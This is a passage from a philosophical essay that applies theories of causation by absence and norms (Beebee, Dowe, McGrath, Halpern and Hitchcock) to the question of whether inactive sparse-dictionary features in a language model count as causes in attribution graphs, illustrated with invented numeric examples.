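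Her defence rests on the difference between causing an event and explaining it. She borrows Lewis's earlier idea that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, which doesn't require naming a cause. If Oswald shot Kennedy, it is true that Kennedy died because somebody shot him. But there was no event of somebody or other shooting him in addition to Oswald's shooting him. Saying that somebody shot him gives information about the causal history without identifying the event that caused his death.

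Beebee applies this to Flora, who usually waters her neighbour's orchids but stops, and the orchids die. On Beebee's view, Flora's failure did not cause their death, but it is true that they died because she didn't water them. We learn from the explanation that the causal history included no watering by Flora, and that if she had watered the orchids, their roots would have taken up the water and kept the cells alive.

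In the invented example, only active features could then be causes of the answer. It would still be true that the model answered because A was inactive, but equally true that it answered because H was inactive. Beebee separates true explanations from adequate ones, which must also suit the reason for asking. It is true that she attended a seminar because no hungry polar bear attacked her, but it is hard to imagine that explanation satisfying anyone. She thinks people mistake this kind of irrelevance for falsity, and she grants that her opponents can say the same.

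Her view is appealing partly because it seems to justify leaving inactive features out of attribution graphs. If they are never causes, they don't belong in a graph of causes. An explanation of the answer would then consist of the graph and a separate list of what would have happened if certain features had been active.

Botterill and Lavelle find it mysterious that a causal explanation could cite something with no causal influence. They suggest that Beebee could treat absences as background conditions. For example, striking a match causes it to light, and oxygen is normally just a background condition, but a lack of oxygen may explain why a match didn't light.

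Dowe's view is close to Beebee's, but he gives the excluded cases a name and a definition. He thinks of a causal process as an object that carries a conserved quantity, such as energy, and an absence carries none. Dowe (2009), in *Prevention and Omission*, offers a way of handling absences that he thinks will also work for most other theories of causation. He calls the relation between an absence and its apparent effect quasi-causation. Botterill and Lavelle quote his definition, in which the absence of A quasi-caused B if B occurred and A did not, and there was some x such that

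1. x caused B, and
2. if A had occurred, it would have prevented B by interacting with x.

In the invented example, let B be the answer and let x be the active features that promote it. If feature A had been active, its effect would have combined with theirs and prevented the answer, so A's inactivity quasi-caused the answer. But so did the inactivity of H and of P. Botterill and Lavelle object more generally that Dowe's account has as many quasi-causes as Lewis's has causes.

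Dowe also defines prevention, and that definition does separate A from H. One thing prevents another if it interacts with a process that would otherwise have brought the other about. K prevents A from being active in this sense, because something else in the model would otherwise have raised A's pre-activation to 6. If H is inactive only because nothing in the prompt is harmful, then no process was about to activate it, so nothing prevented it from being active. But Dowe's definition of quasi-causation by omission doesn't depend on whether anything prevented the absent event, so this difference doesn't affect which absences count.

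### The feature that works through an absence

Feature K is a harder case for the restrictive view. K is active, and the answer depends on it, but only because K keeps A inactive. If absences are neither causes nor effects, there seems to be no causal chain from K to the answer. The restrictive view then excludes both K and A, which leaves nothing of the explanation that the Anthropic researchers gave for Haiku's answer.

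This problem also arises outside language models. Botterill and Lavelle point out that a guillotine kills by stopping oxygenated blood from reaching the brain. If nothing can cause an effect by way of an absence, then being guillotined doesn't cause death. Lewis discusses Ned Hall's case of a fighter pilot who shoots down an enemy interceptor that would otherwise have shot down a bomber, which goes on to destroy its target. No continuous process links the pilot's shot to the target's destruction, but Lewis counts the shot as a cause. On his view, K is a cause for the same reason.

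Excluding K seems stranger given the size of its effect. When K is 3, A is still active, at 1.5, and every step from K to the gap goes through an active feature. When K is 4, A is inactive and the gap is larger, so K does more to produce the answer but no longer has a path made up of active features. A defender of the restrictive view could say that K isn't a cause in either case, because what helps the answer when K is 3 is that A is no higher than 1.5, which is another absence. That is consistent, but it also means denying that "can't answer" features are causes when they are only weaker, as on the Jordan prompt.

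Beebee could accept that K doesn't cause the answer but insist that K explains it. "The model answered because K was active" would still be true, and a researcher could still learn from it which feature to change to get a different output. But she would have to say the same about the guillotine, which is much harder to believe.

She also has a reply that concedes less. K's activity and the answer are both events, so both can have a place in her network. If counterfactual dependence between events is enough for causation, K is a cause, because the answer depends on it. K fails to count as a cause only if we also require an unbroken chain of events between cause and effect, and she can deny that absences are causes without accepting that requirement. Lewis, for example, allows one event to influence a separate event with nothing relevant between them. In an attribution graph, this would mean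 adding an edge of 6 from K straight to the gap. The graph would then give the right total for K, but it wouldn't show that the edge exists only because of A.

Dowe can say that K prevented A from being active and that A's inactivity quasi-caused the answer, so K is a quasi-cause of the answer. He suggests that people don't usually distinguish causes from quasi-causes because they can't tell which they are dealing with. Chains that look like ordinary causation may contain unnoticed absences.

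This is a particular difficulty for sparse dictionaries, because whether a chain contains an absence can depend on the dictionary. Suppose a second dictionary for the same model replaces feature A with a feature N for questions that the model can answer. N's value is 1.5 times K's, and each unit of N raises the gap by 1 from a starting point of −3.

| K | A in the first dictionary | N in the second dictionary | Gap in both |
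|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | −3 |

N's direction in the activations is the reverse of A's, and a change in the decoder's constant b makes up the difference. In the second dictionary, K produces the answer by activating N, so the chain contains no absence. Training could even favour this version, because it penalises every active feature and N would be active on at most 40 per cent of prompts in the example, compared with 60 per cent for A.

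A restrictive view applied to features would make K a cause in one dictionary but not the other, although the model is the same. Dowe could say that the physical processes in the computer settle the question and that dictionaries are only descriptions. But then a researcher who has only the features can't tell whether K is a cause or a quasi-cause. The permissive view avoids this problem for K because the model's answer depends on K in both dictionaries.

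Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* takes a position between the two views by distinguishing production from dependence. One domino produces the fall of the next by transferring force to it, whereas a plant's death depends on the gardener's failure to water it. On this account, the answer depends on K but isn't produced by it. An attribution graph is closer to a record of production, while an experiment that removes K measures dependence, so the two can give different results without either being wrong.

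Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, argues that double prevention is causation only when it interrupts something that is already preventing the effect. K seems to act too early to meet this condition. The model computes A once for each token, after K, so on this token A never starts to promote the apology. Although A is active on most other prompts, it was never on here for K to turn off, so K would not be a cause on Skow's account.

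### Choosing what to report

Suppose the dictionary has 3,000 inactive features that would each have produced an apology if switched on. On the permissive view, a researcher has 3,000 causes of the answer. On Beebee's view, she has 3,000 true explanations that don't name a cause, and on Dowe's she has 3,000 quasi-causes. In each case the same tests produce the same list, and she still has to decide which features to put in a report.

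Lewis and Beebee both make that decision depend on the conversation. This works when one person asks another a question, because the question shows what the asker wants to know. Software that draws a graph from a prompt and an output has no such question. A user could supply one, such as why the model didn't say "I don't know", but someone who knows to ask that already half suspects that a "can't answer" feature is involved.

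Researchers therefore need a rule for relevance that they can apply without knowing who is asking. Beebee's discussion suggests one, since she finds that people single out absences that are abnormal or violate a norm. She refuses to make norms part of causation itself, as she doesn't think causal facts depend on human standards. But someone who accepts her view could still use norms to choose which true explanations to report, because that choice doesn't change the causal facts.

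## Citing the features that should have been active

When a plant dies for lack of water, we blame the gardener and not the Queen, because only the gardener was expected to water it. This suggests that an absence is a cause if the effect depends on it and something else should have happened instead. For a sparse dictionary, we would cite an inactive feature if it should have been active and switching it on would have changed the output. But it is hard to say what "should" means for a single feature of a trained network.

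### Two versions of the rule

Beebee sets the rule out in order to reject it. In her version, the absence of an event of type X caused an event b if and only if

1. b would not have occurred if an event of type X had occurred, and
2. the absence is abnormal, or it violates a moral, legal, epistemic or other norm.

An epistemic norm concerns what someone ought to know. When a drug has a harmful side effect, we cite the manufacturer's failure to warn people as a cause of the harm if the manufacturer knew of the risk or should have found out, but not if nobody could have foreseen it.

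Condition 1 is counterfactual dependence, and condition 2 picks out the abnormal absences among those that meet condition 1. The idea of abnormality comes from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré. A geranium survives a London winter because there is no frost. Frost is usual there, so its absence is abnormal and counts as a cause. No koala ate the geranium either, but that is normal, so it doesn't count. Other cases need a different kind of norm. Suppose a man ignores his dog's eye infection and the dog goes blind. Beebee agrees with the legal scholar Jane Stapleton that we would cite his neglect even if he had always neglected the dog. Neglect would then be usual for him, but he still ought to have acted.

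Beebee thinks this definition matches ordinary judgments as well as anyone could want, but she objects to using it as an account of what causation is.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath defended a similar rule in 2005 and offered hers as an account of causation. According to her formula, quoted in *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016), an omission causes an event if both occur and the omitted event is a "normal would-be preventer" of what happened. A would-be preventer is something that would have prevented the event. It is normal if, had something prevented the event, it would have been normal for the would-be preventer to be what did so.

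McGrath allows many standards of normality. Alarm clocks should ring at the set time, hearts should pump blood and people should keep their promises. What is normal can be rare. Tadpoles normally grow into frogs, for example, although most get eaten first. But a regularity can also set a standard. Her character Larry always lies about his age. One birthday he tells the truth, and a friend puts a forty-first candle on his cake. Although telling the truth is normal in conversation, it is abnormal for Larry. McGrath requires abnormality by only one standard, so Larry's not lying is a cause of the extra candle.

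The "can't answer" features are rather like Larry. They seem to be on by default when Haiku acts as an assistant, and the question about Michael Jordan is an exception. By that standard, their inactivity helped cause the answer "Basketball".

Beebee's version depends on whether an inactive feature's inactivity is abnormal, while McGrath's depends on whether the feature would normally have been the one to prevent the answer, had something prevented it. In the invented example, A is strongly active on about 59 per cent of assistant prompts, H on 2 per cent and P on 1 per cent. If other prompts work like the one in the example, more than nine in ten apologies involve A. A is therefore the feature that normally prevents answers, so McGrath's version cites A but not H or P.

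### How people judge omissions

The main evidence for the rule comes from experiments on how people use the word "cause". In a study by Knobe and Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors may not, but both usually do. One day a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left when she needs one. People said the professor's action caused the shortage. The two actions were equally typical, so the difference in judgment came from a prescriptive norm.

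That study concerned actions, but Clarke and colleagues tested omissions, using a story about two drivers who collide because neither brakes. People were more willing to call a driver's failure to brake a cause when she had a red light than when she had a green one. The selection rule needs evidence that people accept one omission as a cause and reject the other. As Henne and colleagues point out, a difference in ratings doesn't show this. People might reject both, one more firmly than the other.

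Henne and colleagues ran two online experiments on when people judge an omission to be a cause. In the first, 58 people read about an invented ball game in which Zach doesn't warn his teammate Harmon about an opponent, who then knocks Harmon out of the game. When the rules allowed Zach to speak, 72 per cent agreed that Harmon got out because Zach didn't tell him. When the rules forbade it, 24 per cent agreed.

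In the second experiment, 65 people read about a machine that breaks down because neither Janet nor Kate oils it. Oiling it was Janet's job in both versions of the story. When Kate was the backup, 92 per cent said that her omission caused the breakdown, compared with 21 per cent when oiling it wasn't her job. Nearly everyone cited Janet, whether or not Kate was also responsible. The rule likewise allows several inactive features to be causes of the same output.

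These results fit the rule well, but the samples are small and the questions invite participants to guess what the experimenter wants. Henne and colleagues therefore ran a memory test on 136 people. Participants read that Kate's not oiling the machine "allowed" it to break down, and later had to fill in the missing verb. When Kate was the backup, 71 per cent wrongly remembered a form of "cause", compared with 48 per cent when she wasn't. The norm affected memory, but much less than it had affected the direct answers.

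Another experiment tested Beebee's claim that people mistake explanations for causes. Henne and colleagues asked 148 economics students either whether Kate's omission caused the machine's breakdown or whether the machine broke down because she didn't oil it. Average agreement was almost the same, at 10.73 and 10.63 on a 14-point scale, and students who did better on a test of reflective thinking answered no differently. The researchers take this as some evidence against Beebee but call for further studies, and the evidence seems weak to me.

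Beebee expects ordinary speakers to treat the two statements alike, so her view predicts equal agreement. A short test of whether people check their first answer is also weak evidence of whether they separate causing from explaining.

Another worry is that people hear a question about causes as a question about blame. In *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, Güver and Kneer (2025) describe a collision between Lauren, who sidesteps after a cat startles her, and Mark, who is rollerblading. Participants overwhelmingly name the cat as the cause, unless a rule bans rollerblading on the path, in which case they name Mark. Güver and Kneer note several competing explanations for this effect. If the explanation is blame, the effect may not carry over to features, since people don't blame features.

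Norms can affect causal judgments about parts of a machine, even in a story with no people, according to an experiment in Henne's *Omissions, Causation, and Modality* (2019). The 852 participants, split across six conditions, saw pictures of a machine whose speaker plays music when a blue wire is not touching a battery. A safety switch determined whether the wire was supposed to touch it. Participants then chose whether the wire's not touching the battery "causes" or "allows" the music. Among those who saw only the machine's actual state, more chose "causes" when the wire was supposed to be touching the battery. The effect was significant but small (0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1).

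In a second experiment, with 557 people, Henne showed participants the alternatives and told them which combinations were impossible. The norm no longer made a detectable difference, and the verb people chose depended on which combinations were possible. A third experiment, with 533 people and a football video game, gave the same result. Henne suggests that norms work by making some alternatives seem more relevant, so their effect fades once people consider all the relevant ones. These results don't prove that the norm had no effect, and the experiments tested which of two verbs people chose, not whether they would cite an omission at all.

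Still, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to use norms to choose features. A researcher who has calculated the effect of every inactive feature is like Henne's better-informed participants. She can see that A and H have the same effect, since turning on either one changes the model's output from an answer to an apology. If Henne is right, the researcher may have preferred A because she thought of that alternative first.

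Henne's distinction between "allows" and "causes" also applies to A. His participants tended to prefer "allows" when the effect could fail to occur despite the omission. Across many prompts, A's inactivity only allows the model to answer, because the model can still refuse a harmful request when A is inactive. On the one prompt in the example, with everything else fixed, the model always answers when A is inactive, so "causes" fits better.

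Blanchard (2021), in *Invariance and Causation by Absence*, considers three influences on these judgments: normality, how stable the dependence is when circumstances change, and how finely the effect varies with the cause. He treats how much each contributes as an empirical question.

### How often the feature is active

Language models make no promises, so a norm for a feature must have another source. It could be statistical (how often the feature is active in such contexts), functional (what training shaped it to do) or prescriptive (what the developer says the model ought to do). We can compare these by adding a second invented prompt to the original one, where the model knows the answer. The second prompt asks for a fact about someone whose name the model recognizes, but the model doesn't know the fact and makes one up. K, A and the gap have the same values as before. The Karpathy prompt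 is a real example of this second kind, although its known-name features were weaker than those for Jordan.

The statistical norm is the easiest to apply. A researcher counts how often each feature is active on a set of prompts, chooses a cut-off, such as 50 per cent, and cites an inactive feature if its rate exceeds the cut-off and the output depends on it. On assistant prompts, A is active 60 per cent of the time, while H, P and G are each active 2 per cent of the time or less, so the researcher would cite only A.

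This rule greatly shortens the list. The activation rates of all the features in a dictionary add up to the average number active at once, which is 235 in the largest Haiku dictionary. Fewer than 470 features can therefore be active more than half the time, since 470 × 0.5 = 235. Even with a cut-off of 2 per cent, the limit is 11,750 features out of 30 million. The researcher can apply the rule without labels for the features or a theory of what they are for.

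But the rule's result also depends on how narrow the dictionary's features are. If a larger dictionary replaced A with ten narrower features, each active on 6 per cent of assistant prompts, none would reach the cut-off of one half, so the rule would cite nothing even though the model was the same.

The reference class problem is a more serious difficulty. A case belongs to many classes, and an event can be more common in some than in others. For example, the prompt about a famous person is both an assistant prompt and a prompt that names a known person.

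| Comparison class | A is inactive on | Is A's inactivity unusual? |
|---|---|---|
| all assistant prompts | 40% | somewhat |
| assistant prompts where K is active | 98% | no |
| this exact prompt, repeated | 100% | no |

With the second class, the rule no longer cites A. But if harmful requests are as common in that class as elsewhere, H is also inactive on 98 per cent of its prompts, so no cut-off lets the rule cite one without the other.

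McGrath's version does worse on that class. When K and A are both active in the example, A only reaches 1.5 and the model still answers, so any apologies in that class must involve another feature, such as H or P. If something had prevented the answer, it would normally have been H or P, so McGrath's test would cite them instead of A.

Beebee finds the same problem with Flora and the orchids. Suppose Flora often does favours for her neighbours but always stops after about a month. When she stops watering the orchids after thirty days, her failure is abnormal compared with the previous thirty days but normal compared with her usual pattern. Beebee sees no principled way to choose between the two comparisons.

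Sytsma, Livengood and Rose found that people's causal judgments follow what is typical for the individual rather than for the population (cited in a note in Henne 2013, *Cause by Omission and Norms*). This suggests comparing A with its own past activity instead of with other features. That helps a little, because the average feature in the Haiku dictionary is active on only about eight tokens in a million, and by that standard no inactivity is unusual. But A's own activity still varies with the kind of prompt.

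An explanation of the answer needs a class of prompts that is not defined by K's activity. K suppresses A, so A's inactivity will look normal if the class includes only prompts where K is active. Choosing the narrowest class with enough data, as an insurer would when estimating a risk, is therefore a mistake here. But to know to leave K out of the definition, the researcher must already have found that K suppresses A, which is information about the circuit, not about frequencies.

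McGrath might reply that a feature's inactivity need only be abnormal for one class of prompts, and that A's is abnormal for assistant prompts in general. But without limits on the classes, any inactive feature could be cited. For example, H is nearly always active in the class that contains every harmful request plus this one prompt, so its inactivity here would count as abnormal. Nobody would take that class seriously, but activation frequencies alone give no reason to reject it.

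### What the feature is for

Evolution kept hearts because they pumped blood, so we can say a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning, however common heart disease is. Training similarly keeps weights that lead to better scores. Since fine-tuning discourages guessing, we can reasonably describe A's function as producing an apology when the model doesn't know the answer.

On this description, A should be inactive when the model knows the answer, so the functional rule doesn't cite its inactivity on the first prompt. But the Anthropic researchers needed A's inactivity to explain the answer on this kind of prompt. *Absence and Abnormality* argues that cases of double prevention are counterexamples to rules that require an abnormal absence. On the second prompt, the functional rule does cite A's inactivity, because the model didn't know the answer and A should have been active.

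That result depends on describing A's function correctly. Training might instead have shaped A to produce an apology when a name is unfamiliar. The two descriptions match on most prompts, because models usually know something about familiar names, but they differ on the second prompt, where the name is familiar and the fact is missing. If A's function concerns unfamiliar names, A did not malfunction when the model invented an answer.

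The training data might settle this. If fine-tuning included familiar names with facts the model didn't know, and penalised it for inventing them, training pushed A towards the first function. If it included only obscure names, training never distinguished between the two functions. Even then, the feature may have an older function. The results of Ferrando and colleagues suggest that Gemma already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones before fine-tuning.

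Strictly speaking, the function of producing apologies belongs to the part of the model that A describes, rather than to A. A language model's training adjusts its weights without reference to a sparse dictionary, which researchers train afterwards on a different objective. That later training shaped A to help copy the model's activations using few active features. A different dictionary might describe the same part of the model with several features, or with none that match it neatly.

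### What the developer asked for

Suppose the developer's policy is for the model to answer when it knows the answer and otherwise say that it doesn't know. The model followed this policy on the first prompt, so we don't cite A under the prescriptive rule. On the second prompt, the model should have apologised, so we have grounds to cite A.

However, the policy only covers what the model writes. Switching on H would also have replaced the invented answer with an apology, and the policy doesn't specify which feature should have produced it. Beebee gives an example from football. England lose a match in which their attacker, Owen, fails to reach a cross in front of the opposing goal. If Seaman, the goalkeeper, had reached it, he would have scored too, but we cite only Owen's failure because scoring is the attacker's job. Similarly, we can use a policy to select A only if we already know that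 producing this kind of apology is A's job, so the prescriptive rule relies on a functional one.

Under a prescriptive norm, we may also cite features that nobody would find by studying the network. In the earlier story about a company that wanted questions about a famous person treated as private, P's inactivity violates the policy. We would therefore cite P and not A, even though the weights and activations are the same as in the original example.

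The table shows what each norm implies about A, assuming that producing the apology is A's job.

| Norm | Model knows the answer | Model invents the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical, compared with all assistant prompts | cite A | cite A |
| Statistical, compared with prompts where K is active | leave out | leave out |
| Functional, apologise when the answer is unknown | leave out | cite A |
| Functional, apologise when the name is unfamiliar | leave out | leave out |
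| Prescriptive, answer only when the answer is known | leave out | cite A |

Only the statistical norm with the broad class leads to citing A on both prompts. It doesn't distinguish a correct answer from an invented one, because A's frequency is the same in either case. The functional and prescriptive norms are more useful for finding the source of an error, but they explain little about why the model got something right.

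The norms also give different answers if a model fails often enough. Beebee notes that people would still judge a drug company's failure to warn of side effects to be a cause of illness even if they knew that the company was disreputable and rarely did the proper tests. If a model invents answers whenever it lacks one, its "can't answer" features may almost never be active. Their inactivity is then statistically normal, so the rule based on frequency doesn't cite it as a cause, even though this is when the problem is worst.

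### Whether causes can depend on norms

Beebee's main objection is that causal facts don't depend on human norms, and that nobody in her philosophical tradition thinks they do. This is persuasive for prescriptive norms. If causes depended on company policies, two companies with different policies could run identical weights on the same prompt, and the output would have different causes at each company.

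McGrath's partial answer is that people don't set all the norms. A drought would kill plants even in a world without people, and hearts should pump blood whatever anyone thinks. Statistical and functional norms for features are similar, since they depend on what the model does and how training changed it.

But Beebee also objects that a norm makes causation relative, and this applies to statistical norms too. Suppose that next month users ask the assistant only about famous people, and A's rate on assistant prompts falls from 60 per cent to 2 per cent. If a user then enters the original prompt, the model does the same calculation, but A's inactivity is no longer a cause of the answer. McGrath accepts that whether an omission is a cause can depend on something remote, such as a promise made long ago. That seems reasonable for the gardener, whose promise concerned this plant, but it is much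 harder to accept that what caused one user's answer depends on what other users asked.

The philosopher Stephen Mumford objects to using abnormality to decide which absences are causes. *Holes, Absence Causation and the Problem of Profligacy* reports his argument that being improbable doesn't make something a cause, since very improbable things happen all the time. Any particular set of six lottery balls is very unlikely, but some such set comes out every week.

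In a large dictionary, some features that are usually active will be inactive on a typical token. If 100 features are each active on 90 per cent of assistant tokens, about ten of them will be inactive on an average assistant token. Each absence is unusual for that feature, but most may have nothing to do with the output.

The rule can avoid this problem because it requires counterfactual dependence as well as abnormality, so it excludes unusual absences that make no difference to the output. This works if dependence means that the output would have changed from an answer to an apology. It works less well if any change in probability is enough, because nearly every feature has some effect and the rule would cite most of the ten. Mumford's point is also still an objection to the idea that abnormality turns a mere condition into a cause. If H and A have the same effect on the gap, A's inactivity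 doesn't matter more on this prompt just because A is active more often on others.

Many defenders of norms can accept that, since they can say that norms govern which causes we cite, not which causes there are. Henne and colleagues report a reason for this practice from Hitchcock and Knobe, who hold that the purpose of causal judgments is to help us decide where to intervene. For the invented answer, a developer who is told that A should have been active knows to look for whatever kept it inactive. Telling the developer that H was inactive doesn't help, because nobody would fix the problem by making the model treat the question as dangerous.

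If this reply is right, A's inactivity is no more a cause than H's, so the selection rule no longer identifies what caused the output. A researcher who reports H instead has made no mistake about the network, although she may not have answered the question being asked. The reply also has the same difficulty as Lewis's view, since it implies that people who flatly deny that the Queen's failure caused the plant's death are wrong.

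McGrath prefers to keep norms in the theory of causation, but she grants that leaving them out might seem only a small drawback, because our intuitions about which claims about omissions are false are not the firmest data. Henne and colleagues suggest that the meaning of "causation" depends partly on how people use the word, and that people use it with norms in mind. Their argument is reasonable for plants and machines but offers less support for features, because claims about features have no settled ordinary use. Henne's later experiments also suggest that people rely less on norms once they see the alternatives.

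If norms only determine which causes to cite, researchers have to state which norm they used. Instead of "A's inactivity caused the answer", they would write "the answer depended on A's inactivity, and A is active on 60 per cent of assistant prompts". Others can check the first part by switching A on and the second by counting. They can also object that assistant prompts were the wrong comparison, which would be harder with the shorter claim because it doesn't state the comparison.

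## Citing departures from a default or normal state

A researcher can keep the causal claim separate from the norm by reporting that the answer depended on A's inactivity and adding how often A is active. Several philosophers and computer scientists have instead put the norm into the causal model, so that one definition covers both what the output depends on and which of those things to cite. The simpler theories give each variable a default value, while later ones rank whole states of a system from more to less normal.

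### Default and deviant values

A variable's default is the value it has when nothing disturbs it, and every other value is deviant. In Newtonian mechanics, for example, a body keeps the same velocity by default, and only a change in velocity needs a cause. The philosophers Peter Menzies (2004), Ned Hall (2007) and Hitchcock (2007) built theories of causation on some form of this distinction.

Philosophers often test such theories on neuron diagrams, in which circles stand for simple neurons and lines show which neurons stimulate or inhibit which others. In *A Model-Invariant Theory of Singular Causation*, Gallow (2017) treats not firing as a neuron's default and firing as deviant. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* includes the list of default values in the causal model, alongside the variables and equations.

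A sparse dictionary resembles a very large neuron diagram, and zero is the obvious default value for its features because nearly every feature is zero on nearly every token. If researchers use that default for every feature and cite only departures from it, they can never cite an inactive feature. In the invented example, they could cite K but not the inactivity of A, H, P or G. This solves the problem of profligacy only by excluding all absences, as Beebee does.

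The zero default also leaves it unclear whether K is a cause. Hitchcock uses self-contained networks to explain when counterfactual dependence is both necessary and sufficient for causation. A network here consists of all the variables on the paths from a possible cause to its effect. It is self-contained if each variable would take its default value whenever its inputs from inside the network took their default values and everything outside stayed unchanged.

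The network from K to the answer contains K, A and the output. If A's default is zero, the network is not self-contained, because A takes the deviant value 6 when K is zero. Hitchcock's condition then doesn't settle whether K caused the answer. If A's default is 6 and the model's default response is an apology, the network is self-contained, and K is a cause because the answer depends on it.

A's default depends on what "undisturbed" means. If it means that no earlier features are active, A's pre-activation is just its constant bⱼ, so A is probably inactive and its default is zero. If it means an ordinary conversation with no familiar name in it, a default of 6 is reasonable, because in Haiku the features for an ordinary conversation with an assistant raise the "can't answer" features.

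If we choose the ordinary conversation, H, P and G still have a default of zero, because each needs something special in the prompt to become active. A is then the only inactive feature that departs from its default, so we cite its inactivity and not theirs. This is the result we wanted, but someone who includes the familiar name in the background would give A a default of zero.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, objects to fixed defaults because what is normal for one variable can depend on the value of another. A doctor normally treats a patient if the hospital has assigned the patient to that doctor, and normally does not otherwise, so "treats the patient" has no single default value. Similarly, A is normally active when K is inactive and normally inactive when K is active.

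### Choosing a replacement value

Researchers make a similar choice when they ablate a feature and replace its value, usually with either zero or the feature's average over a set of inputs. Using the average can reveal an effect of an inactive feature, but using zero can't, because it treats zero as the default.

With the frequencies in the invented example, A averages about 3.56 over assistant prompts. Setting A to 3.56 on the original prompt lowers the gap from 3 to −0.56, and the model apologises. H averages only 0.12, since it has a value of 6 on 2 per cent of prompts, and setting H to 0.12 lowers the gap to 2.88. Setting P or G to its average changes the gap even less. Average ablation therefore picks out only A.

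This works because the average combines how often a feature is active with how strongly it activates. A flips the output only if its average is above 3, so it must be active at 6 on at least half of the prompts. If the researcher averages only over prompts where K is active, A's average drops to 0.03 and nothing flips. An average of 3.56 is also an odd value to test, because A is only ever 0, 1.5 or 6 in the example.

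Average ablation has one advantage over a zero default, which is that it finds almost the same effect in both of the dictionaries described earlier. The second dictionary replaces A with a feature N, which is active when the model can answer. With a default of zero, N's activity is a cause in that dictionary, but A's inactivity isn't one in the original. Setting N to its average of about 2.39 gives a gap of about −0.61, almost the same as for A. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* argues that causation shouldn't vary with the choice of model, and zero defaults fail that requirement here.

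### Conditions for an actual cause

A ranking of whole states can express what a fixed default can't, such as that A's being active is normal only when K is inactive. To use a ranking, we first need a causal model and a definition of an actual cause. The text of the prompt comes from outside the model. The features and the output are inside it, and their values follow from equations. In the invented example these are:

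- A = 6 − 1.5 × K, or 0 if the result is not above 1
- gap = 3 − A − H − 0.8 × P − 0.1 × G
- the output is an answer if the gap is positive, and an apology otherwise

A state gives a value to every variable inside the model. It need not obey the equations, because an intervention can override them.

Simple counterfactual dependence is enough for causation on the definition that Halpern and Pearl published in 2005, but it isn't necessary. Andreas and Günther (2022) discuss a case where two neurons fire and either alone would have made a third one fire. The third neuron doesn't depend on either of them, but if we suppose that one of them is silent, it depends on the other. The 2005 definition allows such suppositions within limits. A variable X with the value x is a cause of an outcome if

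1. X = x and the outcome both occur,
2. there is a group W of other variables, with values w that we may choose, such that
   - (a) the outcome fails to occur if X takes some other value and the variables in W take the values w, and
   - (b) the outcome still occurs if X keeps the value x, whichever of the variables in W we set to their values in w and whichever of the remaining variables we hold at their actual values, and
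3. X is minimal, which matters when X is a set of variables, since no smaller part of the set may meet the first two conditions.

Condition 2(b) stops us from choosing values for W that would overturn the outcome by themselves.

This definition counts the inactivity of H and of P as causes of the answer. If an outcome depends counterfactually on a variable, condition 2 is satisfied with W empty. Since A and H enter the equation for the gap in the same way, the definition treats them alike. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call this the problem of isomorphism. It affects any definition that uses only the equations.

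They illustrate it with two stories. In one, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire. In the other, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The equations for the two stories have the same form, but most people call the match a cause of the fire and deny that the antidote caused the victim's survival.

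### Adding a ranking of normality

Halpern's solution gives each state a number, with higher numbers for less normal states. Condition 2(a) now allows only changes that hold in some state at least as normal as the actual one. The idea comes from the psychologists Kahneman and Miller, who observed that people imagine undoing the exceptional parts of a story more readily than the routine ones.

His main example of an omission is a hospital with 100 doctors. The hospital has assigned Billy to doctor 1, but nobody treats him, and he stays ill. Halpern ranks the states like this:

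| State | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor is responsible for Billy and none treats him | 0 |
| One doctor is responsible for Billy and treats him | 1 |
| One doctor is responsible for Billy and nobody treats him (actual) | 2 |
| One doctor is responsible for Billy and a different one treats him | 3 |

If doctor 1 had treated Billy, the rank would have been 1, which is more normal than the actual state, so doctor 1's omission is a cause. If doctor 2 had treated him, the rank would have been 3, so doctor 2's omission isn't a cause.

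Halpern's wording doesn't quite give this result, because it requires only that the changed values hold in some state at least as normal as the actual one. Doctor 2 treats Billy in one of the states of rank 1, where Billy is his patient, so his omission would meet this condition. Halpern and Hitchcock avoid this problem by ranking the particular state that the intervention produces.

They also replace the numbers with an ordering in which some states can't be compared. Roughly, one state is more normal than another if some variables have more typical values in it and none have less typical ones. If each state is more typical in some respect, we usually can't rank them. In the actual state of the antidote example, the bodyguard adds an antidote, which is unusual, and nobody adds poison. The state needed to show that the antidote mattered has poison, which is also unusual, and no antidote.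 Neither state is at least as normal as the other, so on their account the antidote isn't a cause.

The ordering also lets them grade causes. They call a state that shows a cause made a difference a witness for that cause. A cause often has several witnesses, and the more normal its most normal witness is, the better the cause. This explains why people blame the professor for the missing pens in Knobe and Fraser's story, since it is more normal for a professor to take no pen than for an administrative assistant to take none.

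Grading also explains why we blame an event less the further back it is in the chain leading to an outcome. In a nineteenth-century court case, a match set fire to rum on a ship, the ship burned, its insurer lost heavily, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. The insurer's loss is a better cause of the suicide than the match, because the match could lead to the suicide only under more unusual conditions, such as rum nearby and a particular insurer.

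The framework fits all the views of omissions discussed so far. Suppose a neighbour doesn't water some flowers in hot weather and they die. Whether her omission is a cause depends on how normal it would have been for her to water them:

- If not acting is always more normal than acting, no omission is a cause, which is Beebee's view.
- If watering is as normal as not watering, but cool weather is more normal still, the omission is a cause of a lesser kind than the heat, which is close to Dowe's view.
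- If watering and cool weather are equally normal, the omission is as good a cause as the heat, and so is every other neighbour's, as Lewis thought.
- If the answer depends on whether she had promised to water them, we get McGrath's view.

The same equations are compatible with all four, so the selection depends on the ordering. Giving every feature a default of zero amounts to choosing the first ordering.

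### The ranking applied to the invented example

For features we can use frequency on assistant prompts as the measure of normality. If we consider only K and A, and treat each as simply on or off, there are four states:

| K | A | Share of prompts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0.392 | answer (actual state) |
| on | on | 0.008 | answer when A is 1.5, apology when A is 6 |
| off | on | 0.592 | apology |
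| off | off | 0.008 | answer |

To test A's inactivity, we first switch A on and leave K alone. This produces an apology, but the resulting state fails the normality requirement because its share is 0.008, far below the actual state's 0.392. The true share is even lower, since A is only 1.5 when both features are naturally active, and we have set it to 6.

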